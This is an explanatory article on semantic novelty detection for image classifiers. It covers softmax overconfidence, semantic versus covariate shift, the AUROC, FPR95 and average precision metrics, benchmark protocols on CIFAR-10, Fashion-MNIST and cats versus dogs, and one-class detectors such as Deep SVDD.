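# Semantic novelty detection as a safeguard for deployed image classifiers

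## Why a classifier needs a way to say an image is none of its classes

An image classifier gives each image one label from a fixed list. Developers train it on labelled examples of every class on the list, called the known classes. The usual neural network has no output for a novel class, which is one absent from training. Semantic novelty detection gives each image a novelty score and flags the image when the score is above a chosen threshold, so that a person or a fallback procedure can deal with it.

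A classifier trained only on cats and dogs will label a picture of an airplane "cat" or "dog", because those are its only possible outputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that training rewards a network for learning features that separate cats from dogs, but not features that separate either animal from an airplane. If the airplane happens to have a feature that the network uses to tell dogs from cats, the network may confidently label it "dog", even though no person would see a resemblance.

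### Softmax over a fixed list

The network gets from image to label in two stages. Its earlier layers compute the features, a vector of activations that summarises the image. A final layer then takes a different weighted sum of those features for each class. These sums are the logits, one per class, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the logits z₁ to z_K of K classes into probabilities:

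p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose a classifier trained on cats and dogs is given an image of an airplane and produces a logit of 1 for cat and 4 for dog. Softmax gives dog a probability of e⁴/(e¹ + e⁴), or about 0.95. If both logits were ten lower, at −9 and −6, that would look like evidence against both animals, but the probability of dog would still be about 0.95 because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. Softmax divides by a sum over the known classes to make their probabilities add up to one, and this division cancels any evidence that counts equally against all of them.

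A two-class softmax can get no closer to "neither" than an even split, and a blurred photograph of a cat can produce the same split even when cat is one of the classes. Statisticians separate these two kinds of doubt into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from overlapping classes, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a model's lack of relevant training. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) point out in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that a softmax layer alone can learn to express aleatoric uncertainty, but its confidence does not fall when an input lies far from the training data.

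The exponential in the softmax function turns modest gaps between logits into near-certainty. With two classes, a lead of 3 gives a probability of 95%, and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that when a classifier of handwritten digits was fed random noise, the average probability of the predicted digit was 91%.

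*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero, can become almost certain of one class far from their training data. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and is linear within each. Multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor moves it into a region that extends to infinity, where the gaps between logits keep growing with the factor, so the probability of one class approaches 1. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. The paper also proves that a radial basis function network, whose outputs depend on distance from the training examples, gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from its data. High confidence far from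 the data therefore depends on the network that computes the logits as well as on the softmax formula.

Softmax confidence is still somewhat useful. On common image benchmarks it tends to be lower for unfamiliar images than for known ones, even when it is high in absolute terms, and Pearce and colleagues found that it separates the two far better than guessing would. From diagnostic experiments, they attributed most of the remaining failures to overlap between the final-layer features of novel and known images, and fewer to runaway confidence in empty regions of feature space. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' argument. Overlap is also harder to fix than runaway confidence, because changing the formula applied to the features does not separate features that overlap.

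### Where unfamiliar images turn up

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, set out the practical cases that recur in this literature, including the discovery of new species. Naturalists upload photographs to services such as iNaturalist, which suggest an identification, and a possible new species should trigger a request for expert help instead of a wrong name. Current systems still have this problem. SpeciesNet, the largest of the wildlife classifiers described by Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025) in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, covers about 2,000 species and was trained on more than 60 million images, but it labels an animal outside those species as one of them. In insect surveys, many of the specimens that monitoring systems encounter may belong to undescribed species, according to *TerraIncognita* (2025). Unknown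 species also tend to resemble known ones, and Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CUBE* that the features of an unknown species can lie close to the boundary of one particular known species and so produce confident errors.

In medicine, a classifier may meet a disease it was not trained to recognize. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, took a network trained on eight classes of skin growth, mostly with cancer in view, and applied it to a collection dominated by other conditions, such as eczema and fungal infections. They kept the network's features fixed and fitted a simple new classifier on top. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, was 0.62 on the familiar growths and 0.21 across seven broad categories of the new collection, where guessing would give about 0.14. A general-purpose network with no dermatology training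 reached 0.31 on the same categories. Kunwor and colleagues conclude that narrow training discards variation that does not help to tell a melanoma from a mole but is essential for telling eczema from tinea, a fungal infection. This bears on novelty detection only indirectly, because the experiment measured how well unfamiliar diseases separate from each other, while a detector needs them to separate from the known ones. Still, a detector that uses such features starts with less information than the photograph contained. A similar concern arises with plant disease, where *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of apple orchards, treats novel leaf diseases that resemble the known ones as the most challenging case in practice.

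In the third case, a self-driving car meets a type of vehicle that was absent from its training and moves differently from the vehicles it can recognise. Ahmed and Courville call this scenario contrived. It has the highest stakes of the three cases, but their paper offers the least evidence for it.

The case for semantic novelty detection draws on a broader argument about safety. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues (2016) devoted a section to "robustness to distributional change", meaning how a system behaves when the data it meets in use differ from its training data. They worried that a classifier might give a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody sends the case to a human for inspection, and that a safety check that depends on a trained model, such as a check that a route is clear, might fail without warning. They wanted systems to often perform well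 on the new distribution and to give a signal when they perform badly. A classifier cannot perform well on an image of a novel class, since every available label is wrong, so semantic novelty detection attempts to provide the signal. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) still uses this framing, matching particular causes of distribution shift with particular safety problems.

### Which changes to flag

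Deployed classifiers meet many changes in their images that should not stop them. Semantic shift changes what the images show, so that none of the known labels is right. Covariate shift changes how they look, through lighting, camera or style, but the right label stays the same. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes both shifts using the distribution of images, P(X), and the distribution of labels, P(Y). Covariate shift alters P(X) while the set of labels stays the same. Semantic shift alters P(Y), and therefore P(X) as well.

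A classifier should recognize a dog photographed at dusk, and would be worse at its job if it rejected the image. Huo and colleagues give the example of infrared wildlife pictures taken at night, which look very different from daylight training photographs but show animals from known classes that the system should name. A detector that flagged everything unusual would send each night's pictures back to the staff. A new species does need a flag, because its correct label is not on the classifier's list and robustness to lighting cannot supply it. This is why Ahmed and Courville want systems to be robust to camera and compression effects but to flag changes in the identity of the object.

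Whether a novelty counts as semantic depends on the task. Ahmed and Courville give the example of a kitchen with a bed in the middle, which is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, whereas a system that recognises objects should simply report a bed. For a borderline case, such as a liger when the known classes are lions and tigers, they think the classifier should split its prediction evenly between the two.

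Some researchers think detectors should also flag certain kinds of covariate shift. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that changes in appearance range from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible, and that a detector should catch those that make predictions unreliable. Yang and colleagues also say that a high-risk system, such as a classifier of medical images, may need to reject anything that departs from its training conditions. For ordinary object recognition, it seems right to flag new classes and tolerate new conditions by default, but this is hard when both occur together. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) tested detectors on streams in which known and novel images underwent the same covariate shift, such as a change in the weather, and the methods that relied on information about the training distribution performed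 at roughly chance level.

Several research communities work on this problem under different names. Novelty detection looks for images outside the one or more training classes. Open-set recognition also requires that images from the known classes get the right label. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection literally means flagging any input drawn from a different distribution than the training data, but Yang and colleagues report that most work on it concerns new classes. Anomaly detection also covers physical defects, such as a flaw in a manufactured part. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) reserve that term for settings where some abnormal examples may be hidden in the training data. In practice people use the names interchangeably. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language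 Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that the boundary between open-set recognition and OOD detection had effectively disappeared by 2024 in work with models that link images to text.

### From image to action

The safeguard uses a network to compute an image's features and a scoring rule to turn them into a novelty score. If the score crosses a threshold, the safeguard flags the image, and the flag triggers some action. The features may come from the classifier it protects or from a separate network.

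*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) describes a baseline novelty score equal to one minus the highest softmax probability. Here a higher score always means a more novel image, though many papers score in the opposite direction. The airplane that got 0.95 for dog scores 0.05, so a pipeline with a threshold of 0.3 accepts it and passes on the label "dog". An image that gets 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog scores 0.5, so the pipeline flags it. The rule has every weakness of the softmax, and it may also flag a cat that is merely blurred. Operators usually have no examples of the novel classes to come, but they can use known images to set the threshold, for example at the score that accepts 95% of them.

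What a system should do with an image it flags depends on the setting. Yang and colleagues mention a food classifier that rejects a selfie and a car that warns the driver and hands over control. In novelty detection proper, the flagged images may also be used for later training. Amodei and colleagues noted that asking a person what to do is not always possible, because there may not be time. The system then needs a cautious action it can take by itself.

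### Three measures of a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure of a novelty detector because, if nearly all the test images are known, a detector that never flags anything will be right nearly all the time. Researchers instead collect known and novel test images, usually by withholding some classes of a dataset or by borrowing a second dataset, and measure how well the detector's scores separate the two groups.

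The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. At every threshold, the curve plots the share of novel images flagged against the share of known images flagged. The area is the probability that a random novel image gets a higher novelty score than a random known one, as Hendrycks and Gimpel also explain. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5, and one that separates novel from known images perfectly scores 1.

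AUROC can be calculated by hand for a small set of images. Suppose two novel images score 0.7 and 0.3, and three known images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. There are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of one novel and one known image. The novel image at 0.7 scores higher than all three known images. The one at 0.3 scores higher than those at 0.1 and 0.2 but lower than the one at 0.4. The novel image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

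AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed system uses only one. FPR95 is the share of novel images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known images. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines a false positive as a novel image taken for a known one, so a lower FPR95 is better. With only three known images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold must be 0.4. The detector then rejects the novel image that scores 0.7 and accepts the one that scores 0.3, which makes FPR95 0.5.

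Detectors with similar AUROCs can have very different FPR95s. In the tests by Huo and colleagues on African animals, two detectors had AUROCs of 93.5% and 92.9%, but FPR95s of 14.4% and 28.7%.

Average precision concerns the flagged images. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are novel, and recall is the share of novel images that the detector flags. As the threshold comes down, recall rises in steps, and average precision weights the precision at each step by the gain in recall:

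average precision = Σ_k precision_k × (recall_k − recall_{k−1})

In the example, a threshold just below 0.7 flags one image, which is novel, so precision is 1 and recall rises from 0 to 0.5. The next image, at 0.4, is known, so flagging it adds no recall. A threshold just below 0.3 flags three images, two of them novel, so precision is 2/3 and recall reaches 1. The sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83, which matches the AUROC only by coincidence for these five scores.

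The chance levels differ, however. As *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification* (2020) explains, a random detector's area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates, equals the share of positive images in the test. Here the positives are the novel images, two out of five, so chance is 0.4. It falls as novel images become rarer, so an average precision means little unless that share is also reported. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a classifier of ten kinds of object and animal on photographs of scenes, the area with novel images as positives was 97%, but random scores would have given 67%.

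## How detectors are tested on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and cats versus dogs

The share of novel images in a test depends on how researchers build it. They usually start with a labelled dataset and either treat some of its classes as novel or take novel images from a second dataset. *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations* (Golan and El-Yaniv, 2018) compared detectors on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and cats versus dogs, and later researchers have reused much of its set-up. None of these datasets was created to test novelty detection, and their origins affect what a detector can exploit.

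### The three datasets

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, taken from a much larger collection of tiny images. Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, each with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the classes do not overlap: "automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. A pickup is therefore novel to a CIFAR-10 classifier, but probably hard to flag because it resembles two known classes. Pickups can appear in tests that take their novel images from CIFAR-100, a companion dataset whose 100 classes include pickup trucks.

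Fashion-MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images, each 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes: T-shirt or top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandal, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boot. Each class has 6,000 training images and 1,000 test images. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, made the dataset from the online shop Zalando's product photographs as a harder replacement for MNIST, the standard handwritten-digit dataset. They took a front view of each product, trimmed the pale margins, shrank the longer side to 28 pixels, sharpened the outlines, centred the item, inverted the brightness and removed the colour. They left out white products because these hardly stood out from the background. The labels are Zalando's "silhouette codes", which the company's fashion experts assign by hand.

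The cats versus dogs dataset comes from a security test. *Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) describes a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, in which the user picks out the cats from 12 photographs of cats and dogs. In user studies, people passed 99.6% of the time, in under half a minute. The designers estimated that a computer's chance of passing was no more than 1 in 54,000, unless machine vision improved greatly. The photographs came from Petfinder, a pet adoption website, which supplied more than three million pictures sorted by hand at animal shelters. Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, later released a subset. Golan and El-Yaniv describe 12,500 images of each animal, whereas Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Cats Vs. Dogs* lists a public version with 23,410 images, after the removal of 1,738 corrupted ones. Two papers that report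 results on "cats versus dogs" may therefore have used slightly different images.

Golan and El-Yaniv scaled all pixel values to lie between −1 and 1. They kept CIFAR-10 images at their original 32 by 32 pixels and added a border of zeros to Fashion-MNIST images to make them the same size, so that the same network design could process both. They rescaled the cat and dog photographs from an average of roughly 360 by 400 pixels to 64 by 64, which leaves about one pixel for every 35 in the original but four times as many as in a CIFAR-10 image. They used 10,000 images of each animal for training and 2,500 for testing.

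Other researchers prepare the images differently, which can change the results a great deal. In *Do We Really Need to Learn Representations from In-domain Data*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2021) used a network that expects larger inputs, so they enlarged the CIFAR images eightfold and cropped them to 224 by 224 pixels. On CIFAR-100, changing only how the images were enlarged, from copying the nearest pixel to a smoother interpolation, raised AUROC from 0.81 to 0.93.

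### What makes each dataset hard

Fashion-MNIST has no scenery or colour, so a detector can use little except an item's outline and its pattern of light and dark. These are often enough to tell items apart, because a sneaker and a dress, for example, fill different parts of the frame. Garments with similar outlines, such as shirts, T-shirts, pullovers and coats, are harder. Simple classifiers that work directly on the pixels label almost 90% of the test images correctly, so a high AUROC on this dataset is weak evidence that a detector would work on ordinary photographs.

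In CIFAR-10 the objects vary in pose, size, colour and surroundings, so a class has no fixed outline. A bird in flight may share more pixel values with an airplane against the same sky than with a bird on a branch. The dataset also mixes near and far novelty. If cat is the known class, dogs are near and ships are far, and a single average over all novel images does not show whether the detector missed the dogs or the ships. Backgrounds can help a detector tell ships from cats, since ships tend to be on water.

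Cats versus dogs tests only near novelty, because the known and novel images both show furry, four-legged pets. The dataset's Hugging Face card describes a wide variety of backgrounds, angles, poses and lighting. A sofa or a lawn gives little indication of which animal is in the picture, so a detector needs to use the animal itself. In *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-Class Classification*, Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020) made heatmaps of the regions that most influenced several detectors' scores. One detector sometimes relied on irrelevant parts of the picture, such as a human face behind the pet, even though its AUROC was 0.86.

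A crude detector gives a rough idea of how much harder the photographs in CIFAR-10 and cats versus dogs are than the images in Fashion-MNIST. Golan and El-Yaniv fitted a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training examples, to the raw pixels of each dataset. Its average AUROC was 0.93 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.62 on CIFAR-10 and 0.52 on cats versus dogs, even though they gave it an unfair advantage by choosing the settings that maximized AUROC.

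### One class known, the rest novel

In a one-class test, the researcher picks a single known class, such as cat in CIFAR-10, and trains the detector only on that class's 5,000 training images. The detector then gives a novelty score to all 10,000 test images, 1,000 of cats and 9,000 of the other nine classes. AUROC compares every novel image with every known one, for a total of nine million pairs. The researcher trains and tests a new detector for each of the other classes in the same way, then averages the ten AUROCs. Golan and El-Yaniv trained their own method five times for each class, so its average on CIFAR-10 summarizes 50 trained networks.

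Cats versus dogs needs only two rounds, one with cats as the known class and one with dogs. Golan and El-Yaniv used CIFAR-100's 20 broad groups, such as fish or trees, as the classes because each of the 100 original classes has only 500 training images.

They did not choose a threshold for any of these detectors, so their results measure only how well each one ranks the images.

Average precision is hard to interpret in this test because 90% of the CIFAR-10 test images are novel, so random scores give about 0.9. One of the detectors that Golan and El-Yaniv compared had an average AUROC of 0.53, where guessing would give 0.5. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.91 with novel images as the positives, but 0.12 with known images as the positives. Xiao, Yan and Amit randomly sampled as many novel images as there were known ones, which lowers the chance level for average precision to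 0.5. AUROC should stay about the same, since it does not depend on the ratio of novel to known images.

### One class held out

A hold-out-class test reverses the proportions of known and novel images. The researcher removes one class, say cat, from the CIFAR-10 training data and trains a classifier on the 45,000 labelled images of the other nine. The detector then gives each of the 10,000 test images a novelty score. Of these images, 9,000 belong to known classes and the 1,000 cats are novel, so a random detector has an average precision of about 0.1. The researcher repeats the test with each of the other classes held out in turn, training a new classifier each time, and averages the results. Ahmed and Courville trained three classifiers for each held-out class and also reported how accurately they labelled the known classes, since a deployed system has to both detect novel images and classify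 known ones.

When dogs are held out of cats versus dogs, only cats remain, so the hold-out-class test has the same known and novel images as the one-class test. With only one class left, the classifier's softmax gives that class a probability of 1 for every image, so a detector that relies on softmax confidence cannot work.

A version that needs less computation splits the classes only once. Hendrycks and Gimpel did this with text, training a classifier on 15 of 20 newsgroup topics and treating the other five as novel. Ahmed and Courville advise against relying on a single split because it may favour detectors that exploit some quirk of the chosen classes. Holding out each class in turn makes this less likely but requires training many more networks.

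### Novel images from another dataset

In a cross-dataset test on CIFAR-10, the researcher trains one classifier on all ten classes, uses the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images as the known images, and takes the novel ones from elsewhere. Hendrycks and Gimpel used images from a collection covering 397 kinds of scene, as well as random noise they generated.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* expanded this into a set of tests that became standard. It used 10,000 images from TinyImageNet (which has 200 classes), 10,000 from LSUN and 8,925 from iSUN (both collections of scenes), and two sets of 10,000 noise images. TinyImageNet and LSUN each appeared in two versions, one cropped to a random patch of 32 by 32 pixels and the other shrunk to that size. A patch may show only a piece of wall or sky, whereas a shrunken image keeps the layout of the scene.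 The same trained classifier is used for every novel dataset, and each dataset gets its own score.

The paper also tuned two of its detector's settings on 1,000 images from each novel dataset before testing on the rest. It reported that the choice of tuning dataset seemed to matter little, but Ahmed and Courville object to the practice because operators rarely have such images.

The table compares the three tests on CIFAR-10, before anyone sets images aside for tuning.

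| Test | Training images | Known test images | Novel test images | Average precision by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class | 5,000 from one class | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.9 |
| Hold-out-class | 45,000 from nine classes | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Cross-dataset, with LSUN | 50,000 from ten classes | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 |

### Ahmed and Courville's case for holding out classes

The task determines which changes are semantic, so Ahmed and Courville argue that a test of novelty detection means little until its designers state the task. Only semantic shift within that task should count as novelty. They say that wanting an object recogniser to be less sure of a familiar object in an unusual setting amounts to wanting a biased model.

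Cross-dataset tests do badly by this standard, because two collections of images can differ in camera, compression and framing as well as in the objects they show. Ahmed and Courville showed how little these tests can require by building a detector that models only the colour values of individual pixels, without any information about shapes. With CIFAR-10 as the known dataset, its average precision was between 0.97 and 1.00 on four of the five sets of novel photographs. It scored 0.58 on the fifth, the cropped version of LSUN, but measuring how much edge detail an image contained gave about 0.875 there. On the hold-out-class test, the colour detector's average precision was 0.11, close to the chance level of 0.1.

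A detector can therefore get a high cross-dataset score without recognizing any object, though this does not prove that better detectors also rely on colour. TinyImageNet also contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes, so a detector can get credit for flagging a dog that the classifier could have labelled correctly. A hold-out-class test takes known and novel images from the same collection, which removes many, but not all, of the accidental differences between them.

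They prefer average precision because they expect novel images to be rare, and finding them to matter more than avoiding false alarms. Suppose a threshold flags 80% of novel images and 10% of known ones. In the hold-out-class test on CIFAR-10, it flags 800 novel images and 900 known ones, for a precision of 47%. In the one-class test, a threshold with the same rates flags 7,200 novel images and 100 known ones, for a precision of 99%. Both tests give the same point on the ROC curve, so AUROC does not show that more than half the flags in the hold-out-class test are false alarms.

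Average precision depends on the share of novel images, and the 10% share here comes from CIFAR-10's ten equal classes rather than from a real application. If only one image in a hundred were novel, precision at the same threshold would be about 7%.

### The dispute over one-class tests

Ahmed and Courville discourage one-class tests on datasets like CIFAR-10. These tests have a single known class and treat nearly everything else as novel, whereas a classifier with many classes has to separate a new class from all the ones it knows. They also think the tests poorly match real problems with one normal class, where anomalies are often subtle variations of the same object. For example, a screw factory needs to find bent screws, so a test that uses horses and ships as the novel images is of little use to it.

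Detectors that learn from one class are still worth studying. Sohn and colleagues mention manufacturing defects and financial fraud, where normal examples may be the only ones available for training. Xiao, Yan and Amit add that many machine-learning systems do not classify anything, so their training data may have no class labels. They also warn that using particular outside images to represent everything novel can bias a detector. One-class methods can protect an ordinary classifier too, if the researcher pools all its known images and ignores their labels. Xiao, Yan and Amit tested their detector this way, using all of CIFAR-10 as the known data.

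One-class training still requires human sorting, because in the standard test the researcher uses the dataset's labels to make sure that every training image belongs to the known class. Sohn and colleagues also tried training sets in which between 0.5% and 10% of the images were novel, and their detectors got worse as the share rose. They addressed the lack of subtle anomalies by adding a dataset of manufacturing defects and a test in which the known images were faces without glasses and the novel ones were faces with glasses.

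The objection about subtlety seems right for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, but it applies less to cats versus dogs, where the novel class closely resembles the known one. It is also partly an objection to the choice of dataset, since CIFAR-10's classes are just as far apart in a hold-out-class test. Ahmed and Courville acknowledge that many applications need finer distinctions than these.

### Finer distinctions

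For such applications they proposed five groups of similar classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: 12 hounds, 10 cars, 9 snakes, 6 spiders and 6 fungi. The procedure is the same as before. For example, the researcher trains a classifier on five kinds of spider, leaving out black widows, and then checks whether its novelty scores pick out the black widows. Each class has about 1,300 training images but only 50 test images, so the black widow test uses 250 images of the known spiders and 50 of black widows. Random guessing gives an average precision of about 0.17 for spiders and 0.08 for hounds, so scores from different groups are not directly comparable.

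Ahmed and Courville looked through the images before settling on these groups. They rejected a group of beetles because some of its labels overlapped, as with leaf beetles and ladybugs. They could not remove every background clue. Most photographs of ringneck snakes, which are small, show them in somebody's hand, and race cars usually appear on a race track. A detector might therefore flag a ringneck snake because of the hand. Ahmed and Courville recommend collecting images specifically for this kind of test, and holding out each class in turn so that no single background determines the result.

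## Detectors that model what known images look like

A detector can work without class labels or examples of novel images if it has a good enough description of the known ones. It scores each new image by how poorly it fits that description, which may be a boundary around the known images, a network that can reproduce them, or an estimate of how probable an image is. All three can be learned from a single class, and they were the main competing methods in the one-class tests in Golan and El-Yaniv's 2018 comparison.

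### Drawing a boundary

The one-class support vector machine, or one-class SVM, compares a new image with the training images. It usually measures similarity with a Gaussian kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²)

Here x and x′ are two images written as lists of pixel values, and ‖x − x′‖² adds up the squared differences between corresponding pixels. Two identical images have a similarity of 1. The similarity falls towards 0 as the images diverge, and the setting γ controls how fast. The novelty score is

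score(x) = ρ − Σ_i α_i k(x_i, x)

Training chooses a weight α_i for each training image x_i and an offset ρ. An image that resembles many heavily weighted training images gets a low score, and an image with a score above zero lies outside the boundary. The setting ν limits the fraction of training images that may fall outside, so with ν = 0.1, at most 10% do.

Support vector data description (SVDD), a method closely related to the one-class support vector machine (SVM), finds the smallest sphere that holds most of the known images. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) explain in *Deep One-Class Classification* that the two methods are equivalent when they use a Gaussian kernel. They add that both are slow on large datasets, because the computation grows at least with the square of the number of images, and that both usually need someone to design good features first.

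Their own method, Deep SVDD, trains a neural network φ to produce the features. In its simpler version, training minimizes

(1/n) Σ_i ‖φ(x_i; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ_l ‖W_l‖²

The first term is the average squared distance between the network's outputs and a fixed centre c. The second penalises large weights W. After training, the novelty score of an image is its squared distance from c, ‖φ(x; W) − c‖². Ideally, the network can map images of thousands of different cats close to c only by extracting their common features, so an image without those features lands farther away.

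Unfortunately, the network can also map images to the centre without using their content. For example, in a one-layer network φ(x) = wx + b, setting w = 0 and b = c puts every training image exactly on the centre and reduces the distance term to zero, its minimum. Every novel image lands there too, so the detector's AUROC is 0.5. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse, and they proved that several ordinary design choices permit it. A bias term such as b in any hidden layer is enough. A trainable centre also permits it, because training can set all the weights to zero and move the centre to the resulting output. Activation functions with a nonzero upper or lower limit are also risky, since a large weight can push a unit to its limit for every image, making the unit act as a bias term.

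Ruff and colleagues therefore removed all bias terms, used unbounded activations, and fixed the centre at the network's average output before Deep SVDD training began. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) argues that a network without bias terms may learn worse features. It restores them and adds a second task, learning randomly assigned labels, which the network cannot do if all its outputs are the same. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls preventing collapse a recurring question in this line of work, and *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse as the first deficiency of Deep SVDD.

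A milder form of the problem remains even when the network does not collapse. Training uses no novel images, so the objective rewards the network equally for discarding differences among cats and for discarding the features that separate cats from dogs.

### Reproducing the image

An autoencoder has an encoder E that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder D that rebuilds the image from the code. Developers train both on known images to make the rebuilt image match the original, and then use the remaining error as the novelty score:

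score(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

Novelty detection with an autoencoder assumes that a code learned from cats cannot represent an airplane well. Whether this holds depends on the length of the code. Without compression, the autoencoder can copy every image perfectly, including novel ones. With extreme compression, it can do no better than return the average of its training images. Ruff and colleagues consider choosing the right amount of compression the main difficulty of the method, because the developer has no novel images to guide the choice.

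Generative adversarial networks (GANs) offer another way to reproduce images. A GAN's generator G turns a random vector z into an image that resembles the training data. AnoGAN keeps the trained generator fixed and uses gradient descent to search for the vector whose image is closest to the test image x. The novelty score is based on the remaining distance, roughly min_z ‖x − G(z)‖². The method is slow because it repeats this search for every test image. It also shares the autoencoder's difficulty, since a generator that can produce almost anything will come close to novel images too.

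### Estimating how probable an image is

A density model assigns each image a probability density p(x), also called its likelihood, and the novelty score is −log p(x). The oldest such method is kernel density estimation, which places a small Gaussian bump on every training image and adds up the bumps. It works poorly on raw images because they have thousands of dimensions, and a few thousand examples leave nearly all of that space empty.

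Normalizing flows use a neural network instead. The network f is invertible, which means that the original image can be recovered exactly from its output, and training shapes it so that known images end up following a simple distribution p_Z, usually a Gaussian. The density of an image is then

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is high when f maps the image to a probable point. The second term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Training maximizes the average log p(x) over the known images.

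Density models turn out to be closely related to Deep SVDD. Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025), in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, considered flows that stretch space by the same factor everywhere. If p_Z is a Gaussian centred on c with a variance of ½ in each direction, the novelty score becomes

−log p(x) = ‖f(x) − c‖² − log |det ∂f/∂x| + constant

The first term is Deep SVDD's squared distance. The second prevents collapse because squeezing all images towards the centre drives the determinant to zero, which makes −log |det ∂f/∂x| grow without limit. Abu Zaid and colleagues put flows of this kind into existing detectors of manufacturing defects and got better and more stable results.

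### Clothing, small photographs and pets

The table gives the average AUROCs that Golan and El-Yaniv collected in 2018 for one-class tests. They took the Deep SVDD figure from Ruff and colleagues, who had used the same test on CIFAR-10, and ran the other methods themselves.

| Detector | What it models | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Cats versus dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM on pixels | Boundary | 0.620 | 0.928 | 0.517 |
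| One-class SVM on autoencoder codes | Boundary | 0.624 | 0.917 | 0.525 |
| Deep SVDD | Boundary | 0.648 | – | – |
| ADGAN, a GAN method similar to AnoGAN | Reconstruction | 0.553 | 0.884 | 0.494 |
| DSEBM, a network that estimates −log p(x) up to a constant | Density | 0.609 | 0.866 | 0.516 |
| DAGMM, a mixture of Gaussians fitted to autoencoder codes | Density | 0.531 | 0.518 | 0.477 |

Most of these detectors do well on clothing, slightly better than chance on CIFAR-10, and no better than chance on pets. Results differ much more between datasets than between most methods.

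Deep SVDD has the highest score on CIFAR-10, but it had no lead in the experiments of Ruff and colleagues. Averaged over the ten classes, Deep SVDD and the one-class SVM both scored 0.648 and kernel density estimation scored 0.649, so the trained network did no better than methods that predate deep learning, although it did beat them on handwritten digits. Ruff and colleagues had evened out the contrast of the images and compressed the pixels before applying the older methods, which may explain some large differences from Golan and El-Yaniv's results. With trucks as the known class, for example, the one-class SVM scored 0.759 in one paper and 0.506 in the other.

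The success on clothing probably comes from Fashion-MNIST's product pictures being framed uniformly, so that a given pixel means much the same thing in every picture. The pixel between the legs is dark in nearly all pictures of trousers and bright in most pictures of dresses. Subtracting one image from another, pixel by pixel, therefore amounts to comparing two outlines, which is enough for the Gaussian kernel to work well. Scores are lower when the known class has an outline similar to those of other classes. Golan and El-Yaniv's one-class SVM reached 0.990 with ankle boots as the known class, but only 0.834 with shirts.

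Colour, pose and background account for most of the pixel-by-pixel distance between two photographs of pets, and the difference between a cat's face and a dog's contributes very little. The same pixel may show an ear in one picture and a carpet in the next. A black cat on a pale sofa is closer to a black dog on a pale sofa than to a white cat on a dark rug. Compressing the photographs with an autoencoder does not help much, because the autoencoder must store the sofa and the rug to reproduce the picture.

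CIFAR-10 lies between these extremes, and results for its individual classes support this explanation. Ruff and colleagues found that in the classes where kernel density estimation did best, typical images shared a strong overall layout or colour. Most truck pictures were divided horizontally into street and sky, and pictures of deer and of frogs had similar colours throughout. A detector can score well on such classes by modelling the scene, without any information about the features that define a truck.

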